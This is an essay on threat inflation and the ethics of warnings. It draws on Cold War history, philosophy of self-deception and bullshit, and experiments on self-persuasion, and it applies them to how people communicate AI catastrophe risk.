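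Laboratory evidence supports parts of both models. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that less information got through as the interests of speaker and listener diverged, as Crawford and Sobel had predicted. But speakers consistently revealed more than they would have if everyone had been fully strategic. Ottaviani and Squintani think credulous listeners can account for such results and for other experimental evidence that some listeners are deceived. Speakers may also have revealed more because some of them dislike lying.

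Lying can also harm the liar. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk, where a speaker can lie freely, to situations where a speaker can withhold information but not lie. Officials usually work somewhere in between, because journalists, rivals and later investigators may catch them, and a president who has exaggerated once will need Congress to believe him again.

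Leaders who convince people of a danger may then face pressure to act against it in places they hadn't intended. Rosenberg's 2025 paper on threat politics recounts that after Truman's 1947 speech, Republicans used his reasoning to demand more help for the Chinese nationalists against the communists. In 1948, to protect his plans for Europe, Truman approved money for the nationalists that he had warned would go "down a rat hole". None of the models includes this kind of consequence, because in each of them the speaker sends only one message before the game ends.

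### Do scholars blame misperception too readily?

The models assume that the speaker knows how large the danger is. Critics of the strategic account think that leaders often don't know, and that scholars should look first for honest mistakes. Friedman gives three reasons to think that scholars already favor this explanation too often. Social scientists find it flattering, because it makes them the experts who can correct a leader's misperceptions. Its remedies are uncontroversial, which suits analysts with political ambitions. It also leaves out dishonesty, which international relations scholars rarely study, probably because politicians hide it.

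The first two reasons concern what scholars want to believe. They justify some suspicion of the literature, but they cannot show what Truman or anyone else believed, and a flattering explanation may be correct. Friedman warrants the same suspicion, because exposing liars is also flattering work, and most contributors to the book containing his chapter, the Cato Institute's *A Dangerous World*, argue that the world is safe and growing safer for Americans. People who want a smaller military can obviously use the finding that its supporters mislead the public.

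Friedman's third reason, concealment, is a better argument. A leader who exaggerates on purpose has every reason to keep the admission out of the files, so a historian who relies on confessions will underestimate how common dishonesty is. But an honest leader leaves no confession either, so the lack of one isn't evidence of dishonesty. Concealment is a good reason to search harder, especially in records of what officials said among themselves, but it doesn't show what the search will find.

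### Cramer's three panics

Jane Cramer made that search in *National security panics*, her dissertation on the Soviet scares of 1950, 1960 and 1980. She tested eight hypotheses about what caused the overestimates. Some concerned poor information and uncertainty about Soviet strength and intentions. Others concerned two of the mental habits Jervis described, explaining a rival's conduct by its hostile character and reasoning from historical analogies. The rest concerned domestic politics, including overselling a policy to the public, deals among interest groups, competition for votes, and militarism.

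The design can separate these accounts because they predict different private conversations. If officials had sincerely misread the Soviet Union as attribution theory describes, they would have overlooked that Moscow might be reacting to American threats. Cramer examined leaders' private deliberations and found that they knew they were provoking the Soviets. She found no evidence that either psychological habit helped cause the panics. Overselling and militarism best explained the 1950 panic, while electoral politics and militarism best explained those of 1960 and 1980. Uncertainty also didn't match the timing of the later panics well, since it fell sharply between 1957 and 1960 while public fear rose, and it was not significant in 1980.

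The 1950 panic is the hardest of the three to classify. Truman ordered a review of American strategy that January, after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb and the communists had won in China. Paul Nitze of the State Department led the drafting of the resulting document, NSC-68, which warned that the nation's independence might be at stake. Edward Barrett, the department's head of public affairs, proposed what he called a "psychological scare campaign" to win public backing. Acheson's phrase "clearer than truth" also refers to NSC-68, though it often appears in accounts of the 1947 speech. In the 1969 sentence that the historian Curt Cardwell quotes, Acheson was defending the way he and his colleagues wrote the document, and he thought they had done no more than most educators do.

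Nitze was franker still, admitting in 1953 that his group had left its spending estimate out of NSC-68 because other officials would not have endorsed the paper with it in. The chapter *NSC-68* in *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, quotes the admission. The group had concluded that the country needed to spend about $50 billion a year on security, when the defence budget was roughly $13 billion, according to the Vandenberg Coalition (2026). Leaving the estimate out was deception by omission, but it hid the cost of the policy and doesn't directly show whether Nitze overstated the danger.

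He privately expressed alarm about the danger itself, telling colleagues early in the drafting that war seemed considerably more likely than it had the previous autumn. The biography also describes a shared sense of urgency among the planners. Cramer found real uncertainty in 1950, but she denied that it caused the misperceptions, because elites were not overestimating by accident when the misperceptions first formed. She argues that many leaders later came to believe the exaggerations, a process she calls blowback, so private alarm in 1950 does not rule out deliberate exaggeration earlier.

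Friedman's theory only partly fits the episode. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, whose department stood to receive the money, had promised Truman to keep costs down and walked out of a meeting about the draft. The pressure came from Nitze, a State Department planner who did not trust the military chiefs to judge how much they needed. But Nitze had worked with the military services to isolate Johnson, and the services did stand to gain. After North Korea invaded the South in June, the defence budget roughly tripled without the campaign that Nitze had planned.

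Other evidence fits less well with Cramer's rejection of psychology. The day after the invasion, Truman told Elsey, in a conversation that Rosenberg found in the archives, that "Korea is the Greece of the Far East" and that a failure to resist might mean losing the whole Middle East. Truman was reasoning by analogy in private, where he had no voters to persuade. The public was already afraid by then, so the conversation doesn't contradict her account of how the panic began, but it suggests that such habits of reasoning helped to sustain the fear. Private meetings are still imperfect evidence of what officials believed, because officials also exaggerated to one another. Acheson wrote that the purpose of NSC-68 was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'".

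Cramer's conclusion is still the best direct evidence that leaders have inflated threats deliberately. According to a description of a later book version, she reached the same result after adding the Iraq war as a fourth case, and challengers to the executive branch led the exaggeration in two of the four, so a speaker can exaggerate a threat without a president's control over secret information. But her three original cases all come from one country's rivalry with one enemy, and she chose them because the public panicked. If Friedman is right that alarm rarely works, choosing cases this way misses most attempts to frighten the public. A fair estimate of how often leaders exaggerate on purpose would have to include those failed attempts, as well as cases where officials sincerely overestimated a danger and the public paid no attention.

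## Self-deception, bullshit and motivated credulity

An inflated warning may come from honest error or deliberate exaggeration. The speaker may also have no settled belief about the danger, or may sincerely hold a belief he acquired because it suited him.

Suppose an engineer tells a town that its dam has a 20 percent chance of failing when the evidence supports 5 percent. He might have chosen 20 because it sounded serious, without considering whether it was right. He might have wanted the repair contract and let that bias his reading of the test results. He might have accepted the figure from a contractor whose sums he would have checked if they had come out low. Or he might have learned it from a predecessor who made it up to frighten the council. He isn't lying about the risk in any of these cases, because he never says 20 percent while believing 5, but it would be too generous to call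 all four honest mistakes.

### Indifference to the truth

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that a liar needs an opinion about what is true, because he wants to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't need one. Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, quotes Frankfurt's view that the essence of bullshit is "indifference to how things really are". A bullshitter's statement may happen to be correct, as a review in Philosophy Now points out, but he is hiding his lack of interest in whether it is.

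Suppose a consultant is preparing a slide on the chance of a cyberattack on a power grid. He writes "20 percent" because 5 would bore the client and 60 would sound alarmist. He has no belief about what the chance is, so we can't measure a gap between what he believes and what he says. He still deceives the client, who assumes that somebody worked the figure out, and he is to blame for that even if 20 percent turns out to be right.

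Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater enemy of the truth than lying, and in the case of warnings there is a practical reason to agree. An official who knowingly exaggerates a danger will at least notice if it grows or disappears, while a bullshitter won't. But Frankfurt's definition may be too narrow. A press officer dodging a question may take great care to say only true things, because a false statement could end her career, and many people would still call her answer bullshit.

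Frankfurt also denies that the truth about oneself is the easiest truth to know, and concludes that "sincerity itself is bullshit" (quoted in a blog post by Batista, 2020). That goes too far as a general rule, since people often know what they think. But someone who says "I honestly believe the chance is 20 percent" may be less sure of his own belief than he sounds.

### How people deceive themselves

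Philosophers traditionally understood self-deception as ordinary deception in which the deceiver and the deceived are the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two paradoxes that follow from this view. The self-deceiver would have to believe and disbelieve the same thing at once. He would also have to carry out a plan to fool himself without noticing the plan, since a trick rarely works on someone who knows about it.

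Defenders of this intentional view separate the deceiver from the deceived. Some separate them in time. An official involved in something illegal might destroy the records and forge innocent diary entries, expecting to forget doing so. A year later he reads the diary and believes it. Other defenders divide the mind, so that one part hides its intention from another. The first solution doesn't cover the many cases that seem instantaneous, such as a philosopher who reads accurate criticisms of her article and immediately concludes that it is excellent. The second requires divisions in the mind that are themselves puzzling.

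On Alfred Mele's deflationary view, self-deception requires neither a plan nor hidden knowledge of the truth. A desire biases how a person treats the evidence, which leads her to a false belief that her evidence counts against. A mother who badly wants her daughter to have no learning difficulties may explain away each poor report and conclude that all is well, without ever having believed otherwise. Mele later added that the self-deceived person must consciously think there is a significant chance that she is wrong, and must mistake her reasoning for careful thought. His requirement that the belief be false is hard to apply to predictions, because nobody can check them yet. But bias in handling the evidence can be visible long before anyone knows the outcome.

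People's desires can lead them to overestimate a danger, even though they rarely want to be in danger. Philosophers call this "twisted" self-deception, as when a jealous husband becomes convinced of an affair on scant evidence. Mele argues that people demand less evidence for a belief when being wrong about it would do them little harm. The husband dreads being made a fool of, so he would rather wrongly suspect his wife than wrongly trust her. A defence planner who would lose his job over a surprise attack, but not over a wasted budget, has a similar reason to believe the worst. If he does, the unequal penalties have changed how likely he thinks an attack is, as well as what he prepares for.

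People can also have a more direct reason to want a danger to be real. If someone has spent a career preparing for a threat, evidence that the threat is small also suggests that the career mattered less than they had hoped.

How much blame self-deceivers deserve depends partly on which account is right. If they set out to fool themselves, they are responsible in much the same way as other deceivers. Mele, who defends the deflationary view, argues that people can often recognise and resist the influence of their desires, particularly on matters they consider important. Neil Levy replies that they seldom know when they are biased, and so usually lack the control that blame requires. Elizabeth Linehan argues that the duty to scrutinise a belief grows with the harm that acting on it might do to others, a standard that fits public warnings well. Someone who wants a government to spend billions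 on a danger, or to ignore one that might kill millions, therefore has a heavier duty than an author who overrates her own article.

### Believing in order to persuade

In 1976, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. He and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). A conscious liar has to remember the truth while concealing it, which takes effort and may show in his behaviour. Someone who believes the falsehood has nothing to conceal. If others discover the falsehood, they may also punish him less, because he can say he made a mistake.

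The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several objections to the idea that self-deception helps people deceive others. One is that Frankfurt's bullshitter, who is indifferent to the truth, could mislead others just as well while keeping an accurate picture of the world, and so should do better in evolutionary terms than the self-deceiver. Another is that some data suggest people find habitual self-deceivers less trustworthy. A third is that people are bad at detecting lies, so liars may not need to deceive themselves first.

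An experiment in *Why Don't People Lie More* supports that last objection. Students each recorded one true and one false account of a news event, 200 videos in all, and tried to make both convincing. Online viewers, who earned money for guessing correctly, did little better than chance. But the students had expected viewers to believe 67 percent of the true videos and only 51 percent of the false ones. People who overestimate how easily others will detect their lies have a reason to prefer believing what they say, even if the advantage is mostly imaginary, but the evolutionary theory depends on a real advantage.

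Experiments can test a narrower claim that matters more for judging warnings, which is that people who want to persuade others come to believe their own case. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) offered online participants (306 of them, according to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*) a bonus for writing a persuasive text about a fictional man called Mark. Some had to make Mark likable, some unlikable, and the rest could describe him as they saw him. Before writing, they watched short videos of Mark and could stop whenever they liked. For some participants, the videos began with Mark recycling and returning a lost wallet, and ended with him catcalling and punching a friend. For others, the order was reversed.

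Participants who had to write an essay portraying Mark as likable stopped watching sooner when the flattering videos came first. They then thought better of him themselves, and other participants found their essays more convincing. Likewise, those who had to portray him as unlikable stopped sooner when the unflattering videos came first, then thought worse of him and wrote more convincing essays. A person with enough material for an essay may stop early to save time, which need not be self-deception. The participants' error was to form an opinion of Mark as if the remaining videos could not have changed it.

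A 2019 study by the economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele gave participants no choice of evidence. In groups of four, 288 people took an intelligence test and privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, with a prize that rewarded accuracy. Before making the estimate, half of them learned that they could later earn €15 by persuading other participants, who played employers, that they had done well. Half of all participants finish in the top two, so accurate estimates would have averaged 50 percent. People who didn't expect to persuade anyone averaged 57.8 percent, and those who did averaged 62.0 percent, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The difference reached conventional statistical significance only with one unusually pessimistic person in the comparison group included. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8 percent against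 54.4.

The economists then tested whether confidence made people more persuasive. They gave each persuader a hint about his or her result that was wrong a quarter of the time, so that some people became more or less confident by luck. Each persuader then told an employer face to face, in one sentence, his or her chance of being in the top two. Every extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' estimates by about 0.3 points. Much of the effect remained when the economists accounted for the number each persuader had stated, so manner probably mattered as well as words. In some sessions, employers first took a three-minute tutorial in spotting lies, and confidence no longer seemed to help, but a fault in how the hints were distributed makes that result hard to interpret.

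Soldà and co-authors (2020) found the same sequence with written messages. People who expected to persuade others overestimated their performance more, sought feedback in ways likely to flatter them, and became more persuasive as their confidence rose. The effect on belief was small, about 0.1 standard deviations in a 2019 version of the paper.

### Debaters who came round to their own side

These experiments mostly used strangers doing unfamiliar tasks for small sums. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, looked for the effect in people who argue well and by choice. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions at four international debating tournaments. Debaters have 15 minutes to prepare their side, with no research. The organisers assign sides at random, so any difference in belief between the two sides must come from being given that side to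 argue.

Before the speeches began, debaters estimated the probability that factual statements related to the motion were true. On a motion regretting freedom of movement in the EU, one statement concerned how many British people thought the Schengen Area did their country more harm than good. Debaters also estimated the chance that teams supporting the motion would win in most of the other rooms, which measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. In both tasks, more accurate estimates raised their chance of winning a cash prize. Finally, they divided real money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The two sides had given identical factual estimates at the start of the tournament.

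| Gap between supporters and opponents of the motion | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the motion | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence that the motion wins elsewhere | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Charity donations, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

Before the debate, the gaps in factual belief and confidence were each about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the gap in donations could have been due to chance. The later figure for confidence comes only from the two online tournaments, where the gap was already 6.9 points before the debate. So an hour of listening to skilled opponents made no clear difference, even though debaters could name more of the other side's arguments afterwards. About 80 percent of the remaining gap in factual beliefs was still there the next day.

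Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. This is a difficulty for Mele's error-cost explanation, although €50 is a small stake compared with a career. The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among debaters with above-average experience and 10 among the rest, but experience did not reduce the gap in confidence. The tournaments' judges knew about the bias and, if anything, expected it to be larger than it was.

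Schwardmann and colleagues found an average effect only about a fifth as large as earlier laboratory studies had found. The effect varied widely by topic. The gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average for the motion on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, and there was no gap for some other motions.

This doesn't prove that the debaters deceived themselves in order to win. *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020), a blog post by the experimenters, contrasts Trivers and von Hippel's explanation with a simpler one from Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in which people think up arguments to convince others and convince themselves as a by-product. On average, debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. That imbalance accounted for 44 percent of the effect on confidence, but only 14 percent of the effect on factual beliefs.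 Debaters whose beliefs suited their side scored slightly higher, as Trivers and von Hippel would expect, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance.

Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, designed a more direct test. They paid some people to write persuasive messages for or against a social policy, and paid others only to summarise the arguments on one side. If summarising changes beliefs as much as persuading does, the wish to persuade is not needed to explain the change. They state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 paper, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*.

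The speaker is less to blame if the by-product explanation is right. A debater who forgets that he has thought mostly about one side has made an ordinary mistake, close to the sincere misperceptions that Jervis described. On Trivers and von Hippel's theory, the belief exists because it helps to mislead people. In both cases, though, the speaker sincerely believes what he says, and believes it because of the side he had to argue.

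### Leaders who don't check

A leader can also reason soundly and still be misled by the information he lets through. Suppose a defence minister who wants more money for air defence receives 100 reports on a rival's air force. Fifty are alarming and fifty are reassuring, and ten of each are wrong. He accepts the alarming reports without checking them, but has the reassuring ones checked. The checkers find all ten errors, and the corrected reports are alarming. The minister now has 60 alarming reports and 40 reassuring ones. If he had checked both groups, or neither, he would have had 50 of each.

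Nobody in this ministry has lied, and every correction was right. The minister believes what he tells parliament, and can truthfully say that he had doubtful reports checked. This is motivated credulity, which resembles Mele's self-deception, except that the bias is in the minister's choice of what to check and other people supply the content. It can get worse without anyone giving an order. Once analysts notice that reassuring reports come back with questions and alarming ones don't, they have a reason to write fewer reassuring ones. Outside allies, such as a friendly think tank or an exile group with a cause, will also learn that alarming reports draw fewer questions.

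How much the minister is to blame depends on what he knew about the checking. If he never noticed that it was lopsided, he was negligent, and the negligence was more serious because checking was part of his job. If he suspected that the alarming pile contained errors and chose not to look, he comes closer to what the philosopher Richard Holton calls wilful ignorance, which is knowingly ignoring evidence to protect a belief. Outsiders may find it hard to tell these cases apart, and the same difficulty arises with the Iraq weapons claims.

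### When the sales pitch becomes the belief

An exaggeration can also outlast the people who knew it was one. The political scientist Jack Snyder called this "blowback" in his work on why great powers overexpand. A group promotes a frightening story to win support for a policy. Voters, junior officials and future leaders hear the story for years without hearing the group's private doubts, and some of them later run the policy.

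Suppose the evidence indicates that a danger has a 5 percent probability, and officials who know this tell the public it is 20 percent. Their successors grew up with the public figure and believe it. If they report it honestly, the warning is still 15 points too high, but the error is now entirely misperception rather than deception. If they also add 15 points to win a budget, the public hears 35 percent, and the next generation of officials starts out believing that figure.

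The successors believe what they say, and they mostly acquired the belief innocently. They are to blame only to the extent that they could have checked it and didn't. Most of the blame belongs to people who may have retired decades earlier. An official can also come to believe his own exaggeration by repeating it. The debating experiments make this more plausible, since the debaters' beliefs shifted after 15 minutes of preparation, although nobody had asked them to say anything they knew to be false.

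In *National security panics*, Cramer sees both blowback among American leaders and a habit of justifying what the country had already done. Blowback is easier to allege than to prove, because later officials may be alarmed by a myth they inherited or by something that has happened since, such as the invasion of South Korea. A convincing case needs evidence that the first speakers knew they were exaggerating, and that their successors relied on those claims rather than on newer information.

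### People who argue one side for a living

Campaigners who warn that AI could kill everyone, and lobbyists and commentators who dismiss the idea, have far longer than 15 minutes to persuade themselves. Most of them also chose their side, presumably because they already leaned towards it, so the debating results don't explain where their views came from. The results suggest instead that trying to persuade others pushes people further in the direction they already leaned. This applies as much to a company employee who tells lawmakers that catastrophe is science fiction as to a charity worker who raises money by warning of it. Both may also show motivated credulity. The charity worker may pass on a frightening test result without reading how the testers set it up, and the company employee may do the same with a reassuring one.

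Nobody has measured how large these effects are among people who argue about AI. The seven-point gap between debaters came from statements that most of them thought about as likely as not, so it may not carry over to small probabilities. If it did, a shift of three or four points would raise a 1 percent estimate of catastrophe to 4 or 5 percent. But a shift of that size could not by itself account for the concerned group's median of 20 percent in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

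Risking or giving up money for a belief doesn't show that the belief is free of this bias. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that self-persuasion may explain why some financial advisers put their own savings into poorly performing funds that they earn commission for selling. An AI researcher who gives up a salary to campaign, or a founder who stakes a fortune on AI being safe, may likewise be sincere but self-deceived. For the same reason, a private letter that matches a public warning can rule out a lie but not self-deception.

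People seem to judge evidence differently if they take a side before reading it. In a mock trial that Linda Babcock and colleagues ran in 1995, opposing negotiators disagreed much less about a fair settlement if they had read the case before learning which side they would argue. The effect was about one standard deviation, and a later replication found one roughly half as large. An estimate of AI risk that someone wrote down before joining a campaign or a company is therefore better evidence than one they made several years into the job. It still isn't neutral, because it may be why they took the job.

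## When selective emphasis becomes exaggeration

A speaker can mislead people about a danger without saying anything false. The blog post *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, by Zack M. Davis, illustrates this with a trick coin that favors either heads or tails, landing that way two-thirds of the time. The listener doesn't initially know which side it favors. Somebody flips the coin ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads.

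Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, so a listener who considers only the reported flips reaches odds of 8 to 1, or 89 percent. But a listener who knows that this reporter mentions every head and no tails can infer that the other seven flips were tails, which makes the odds 1 to 16, or 6 percent. The first listener is wrong only because he doesn't know how the reporter chose which flips to mention.

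### Lying, spin and concealment

In *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), the political scientist John Mearsheimer classifies speakers by their honesty, whether or not they turn out to be right. A truth teller makes a serious effort to overcome his biases and report the relevant facts fairly. A deceiver tries to keep others from knowing the full truth as he understands it, by lying, spin or concealment. He lies when he states something he knows or suspects is false and hopes others will believe it. He spins when he stresses the facts that help him and plays down the rest. He conceals when he keeps quiet about evidence that would weaken his position. In an American courtroom, a witness must tell the whole truth, but the lawyers may spin the same facts into rival stories as long as they don't knowingly state a falsehood.

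Mearsheimer suggests that people tolerate spin more readily than lies because they can defend themselves against it. They can consider what the speaker wants, ask what he left out and listen to his opponents. In the coin example, they can work out that he reports only heads. Mearsheimer admits that this defence can fail against concealment, since people don't always know what to ask. It can also fail against spin. A commenter on Farrell's (2004) *Ignoble Lies*, which discussed an earlier paper of Mearsheimer's, pointed out that officials had mentioned Saddam Hussein and the September 11 attacks together as often as possible without asserting a link, so there was no claim to refute.

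*Report X Marks the Spot* (Herring and Robinson, 2014), a study of the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons, distinguishes informing from persuading. A government informs when it explains its reasons for a policy without seeking support for it, and persuades when it seeks that support. Persuasion can be honest, but it becomes deceptive through lying, omission (withholding information because the audience might not be persuaded if it had the full picture) or distortion (framing a statement in a deliberately misleading way).

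| What the speaker does | Mearsheimer | Herring and Robinson |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the facts fairly, without seeking support | Truth telling | Informing |
| Seeks support without misleading anyone | Truth telling | Non-deceptive persuasion |
| States something he knows or suspects is false | Lying | Lying |
| Uses true facts to imply something he knows is false | Lying | Distortion |
| Frames the facts to make his case look better than it is | Spin | Distortion |
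| Withholds facts that would weaken his case | Concealment | Omission |

Herring and Robinson treat distortion as equivalent to Mearsheimer's spin, but the fourth row shows that the match is imperfect. Mearsheimer would call the coin reporter a liar if he mentioned the three heads to suggest a bias he knew was not there. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (2021), the philosopher Jennifer Saul reserves "lie" for false statements and describes using a truth to create a false belief as deliberately misleading, so she would not call him a liar. Two critics can therefore agree on what a campaigner said and meant but disagree about whether she lied.

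Every short message leaves something out, so omission alone doesn't make a message an exaggeration. Herring and Robinson distinguish simplifying to show the essence of a situation from manipulating facts to mislead about its essence. An engineer who warns a town that its dam has cracked can leave out the chemistry of the concrete, but if he leaves out that the reservoir is empty, he misleads the town about whether it is in danger. The distinction is harder to apply when people disagree about what the essence is. If a warning says that AI could cause a catastrophe but not how likely that is, someone who thinks the possibility itself is the most important fact may regard the probability as a detail, while someone who thinks the likelihood matters most will regard the warning as missing its main point.

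Herring and Robinson also require evidence of intent before they call a misleading message deceptive, because people can leave things out by accident, through misperception or through self-deception.

### Naming a possibility without its probability

In his Cato Institute chapter, Friedman writes that American leaders commonly inflate threats by "highlighting a dangerous possibility and omitting its probability". His example is a skier on the beginners' slopes of New Hampshire who hears true stories of avalanches elsewhere, but not how unlikely one is on those slopes.

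The stories contain almost no evidence about New Hampshire, yet the skier has a sensible reason to worry more. The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker means by saying something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives an example in which Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." Barb means that she isn't going, but she doesn't say so. If she does have to work but plans to go anyway, she has misled Alan without lying. Listeners normally assume that a remark is relevant and gives them the information they need. The skier therefore reasons that nobody would bring up avalanches on this slope unless they were a real risk there.

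A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words. Barb could add that she might be able to leave work early, and the storyteller could add that avalanches almost never happen on slopes like this one. His willingness to add that helps show why he left it out. He loses little by including the odds if he only left them out to save time, but if he refuses because the skier would stop worrying, he was relying on the omission.

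Friedman concedes that prudent warnings are hard to tell from inflated ones, especially when the speaker's job is to warn. Listeners' inferences depend partly on the speaker's job. Airline passengers who hear how to put on a life jacket don't conclude that their plane will probably come down in the sea, because they know crews give this briefing routinely. Listeners infer much more from a warning when the speaker seldom gives one.

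### Whether misleading is better than lying

Many people feel they behave better when they mislead someone with a true statement than when they lie. Berstler, in *What's the Good of Language?*, gives the example of Judith, who has had only two desserts all week: a burned experiment and her brother's cake, which she finds disgusting. She tells him his cake is the best dessert she has had all week.

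Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that Judith gains nothing morally by choosing her words so carefully. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, sets out the reasoning that lying could be worse than misleading only in its outcome, motive or method. The outcome and motive can be identical, and the choice of method matters no more than an attacker's choice between a knife and a gun. Barber replies that method sometimes matters a great deal, since asking to borrow a neighbour's bicycle is better than taking it at night. He agrees with Saul that the choice between stating and insinuating a falsehood is not such a case. He thinks it matters more whether a speaker expresses the falsehood, in either way, or merely leaves others to conclude it.

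Berstler thinks there is always a reason not to lie that doesn't apply to misleading. Words keep their meanings because people generally use them truthfully, and a liar benefits from that practice without doing her share to maintain it. Someone who misleads without lying has kept to the practice, though Berstler thinks misleading people is usually wrong too. Viebahn objects that some lies don't involve this unfairness and that fairness is not the only moral difference between lying and misleading. *Better lie* argues that misleading is worse, because a liar needs her listener only to accept what she states, while a misleader also exploits the listener's willingness to work out what she means.

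Some followers of Kant say that listeners are responsible for their own inferences. This defence is weak when someone giving a warning chose her words because she knew what people would infer from them.

Speakers and listeners may also judge omissions differently. In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky quotes the abstract of a paper reporting seven experiments with 3,883 participants. People with information to communicate often thought it more ethical to omit something than to tell a well-meant lie, while the people receiving it often thought the opposite. A campaigner who is proud of never saying anything false may therefore leave her audience feeling as deceived as if she had lied.

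### Schneider's double ethical bind

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider faced this problem when he had a sincere warning to give. In the summer of 1988, heat and drought in the United States put the greenhouse effect on the covers of news magazines. In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, an editorial for fellow scientists, Schneider (1988) welcomed the attention but feared that a cold, wet summer the next year would damage their credibility. He wrote that scientists had to include caveats to be loyal to the scientific method, but also had to reach the public if they wanted to prevent harm. A 20-second television spot might reach 50 million people, but it left no time for caveats. He called this a "double ethical bind" and offered no formula for escaping it.

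Schneider described the bind again in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including all their doubts, but are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change. For that they need public support, and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements", he said, and say little about any doubts. Critics often quote this part and leave out the end, where Schneider said that each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

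In 1996 Julian Simon, a prominent critic of environmental pessimism, attributed to Schneider the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Schneider replied in *APS News*, a physicists' newsletter, that he had been criticising soundbite journalism and had campaigned against the idea that the end justifies the means. His 1988 editorial supports this, because it told his colleagues about the same pressures before the interview had caused any controversy. According to Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world*, he also explained the passage as a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media, which fits less well with the editorial.

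Restoring the last sentence doesn't satisfy everyone. The blog post *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) printed the longer version, and its first commenter saw no substantial difference from the shortened one. The commenter had a point, since the restored sentence expresses a hope but doesn't explain how a scientist could say little about doubts and still be honest.

Schneider's practical advice answers the charge better. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, such as his own image of dice. Greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with warm ones, so hot summers become more likely, but no single hot summer proves that the dice are loaded. He also wanted scientists to publish at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that people could look up the caveats, though this helps only those who look. The skier in New Hampshire heard only "what can happen."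 Schneider urged scientists to treat both that and "what are the odds" as scientific questions, and to warn audiences that "what to do" is a choice about values.

### A rule based on what listeners will believe

One candidate for the formula Schneider lacked is that people should not say anything that will predictably move listeners away from the speaker's own estimate. Yudkowsky's *Meta-Honesty* contains a narrower rule, which he first called the "Bayesian code of honesty", that a speaker's words should never be evidence in the wrong direction for a listener who knows when that speaker would lie. The candidate rule applies to ordinary listeners, who seldom know when a speaker would lie.

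Suppose a speaker believes there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, and her listeners initially put the chance at 2 percent. She tells them, "AI could kill everyone." She believes this, but she knows from experience that such audiences come away thinking the chance is 40 percent. She has broken the rule, because her listeners began 8 points below her estimate and end 30 points above it. The same words would be within the rule for a more sceptical audience that moves from 2 percent to 9, since those listeners end up only 1 point from her estimate.

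The rule correctly makes the honesty of a true sentence depend on who is listening. But like the gap between belief and message, it doesn't depend on the real risk, so it can't detect sincere error. A campaigner who has talked herself into believing the risk is 40 percent will pass, and so will a bullshitter, because he has no estimate to compare with his message. Breaking the rule also doesn't prove deliberate exaggeration. A speaker who foresees that listeners will come away believing 40 percent, and regrets it, is careless with the truth, while one who chose the sentence because it would cause more alarm is exaggerating on purpose.

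Whether listeners have moved away from her estimate depends on the measure of distance. In percentage points, listeners who started at 2 percent could end up anywhere between 2 and 18 percent without being further from her estimate of 10 percent. In odds, they started too low by a factor of about 5.4 (1 to 49, compared with her 1 to 9), and an overestimate by the same factor is 38 percent, so 40 percent only just breaks the rule. Both measures also let her overshoot when a better sentence is available. A stricter rule would require her to choose, from the messages she could realistically give, the one that leaves listeners closest to what she believes.

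Real audiences are usually mixed. In the table below, half the listeners trust the speaker and half are sceptical, and everyone starts at 2 percent.

| Message | Trusting listeners end at | Sceptical listeners end at | Average distance from her 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 2% | 8 points |
| "AI could kill everyone" | 40% | 9% | 15.5 points |
| "I think there's a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone" | 10% | 4% | 3 points |

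With these figures, the slogan works better on average than the number only if fewer than one listener in seven is trusting. Even then, it badly misleads those few for the sake of the rest. A television speaker can't choose her audience, so she has good reason to give the number.

Sceptics create a harder problem for the stricter rule. They discount "10 percent" to 4, so she might bring them to exactly 10 by saying "25 percent". That would correct their belief about the danger, but it would be a lie and would mislead them about her own estimate. If they found out, they would discount her next warning more heavily. The rule therefore can't replace the ordinary prohibition on false statements. Mearsheimer notes that there is hardly any stigma for a house buyer who lies about the most he would pay, because both sides expect it. Most people who hear a warning about extinction have not agreed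 to that kind of bargaining.

Emergencies are an exception. Someone who smells smoke in a theatre and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of fire is justified in shouting "Get out!", even though the crowd will assume the building is burning. Explaining the odds could delay the escape and get people killed, and everyone will learn the truth within minutes. Neither reason applies to a campaign that lasts for years, and even Schneider's 20-second spot is long enough to include "about one chance in ten".

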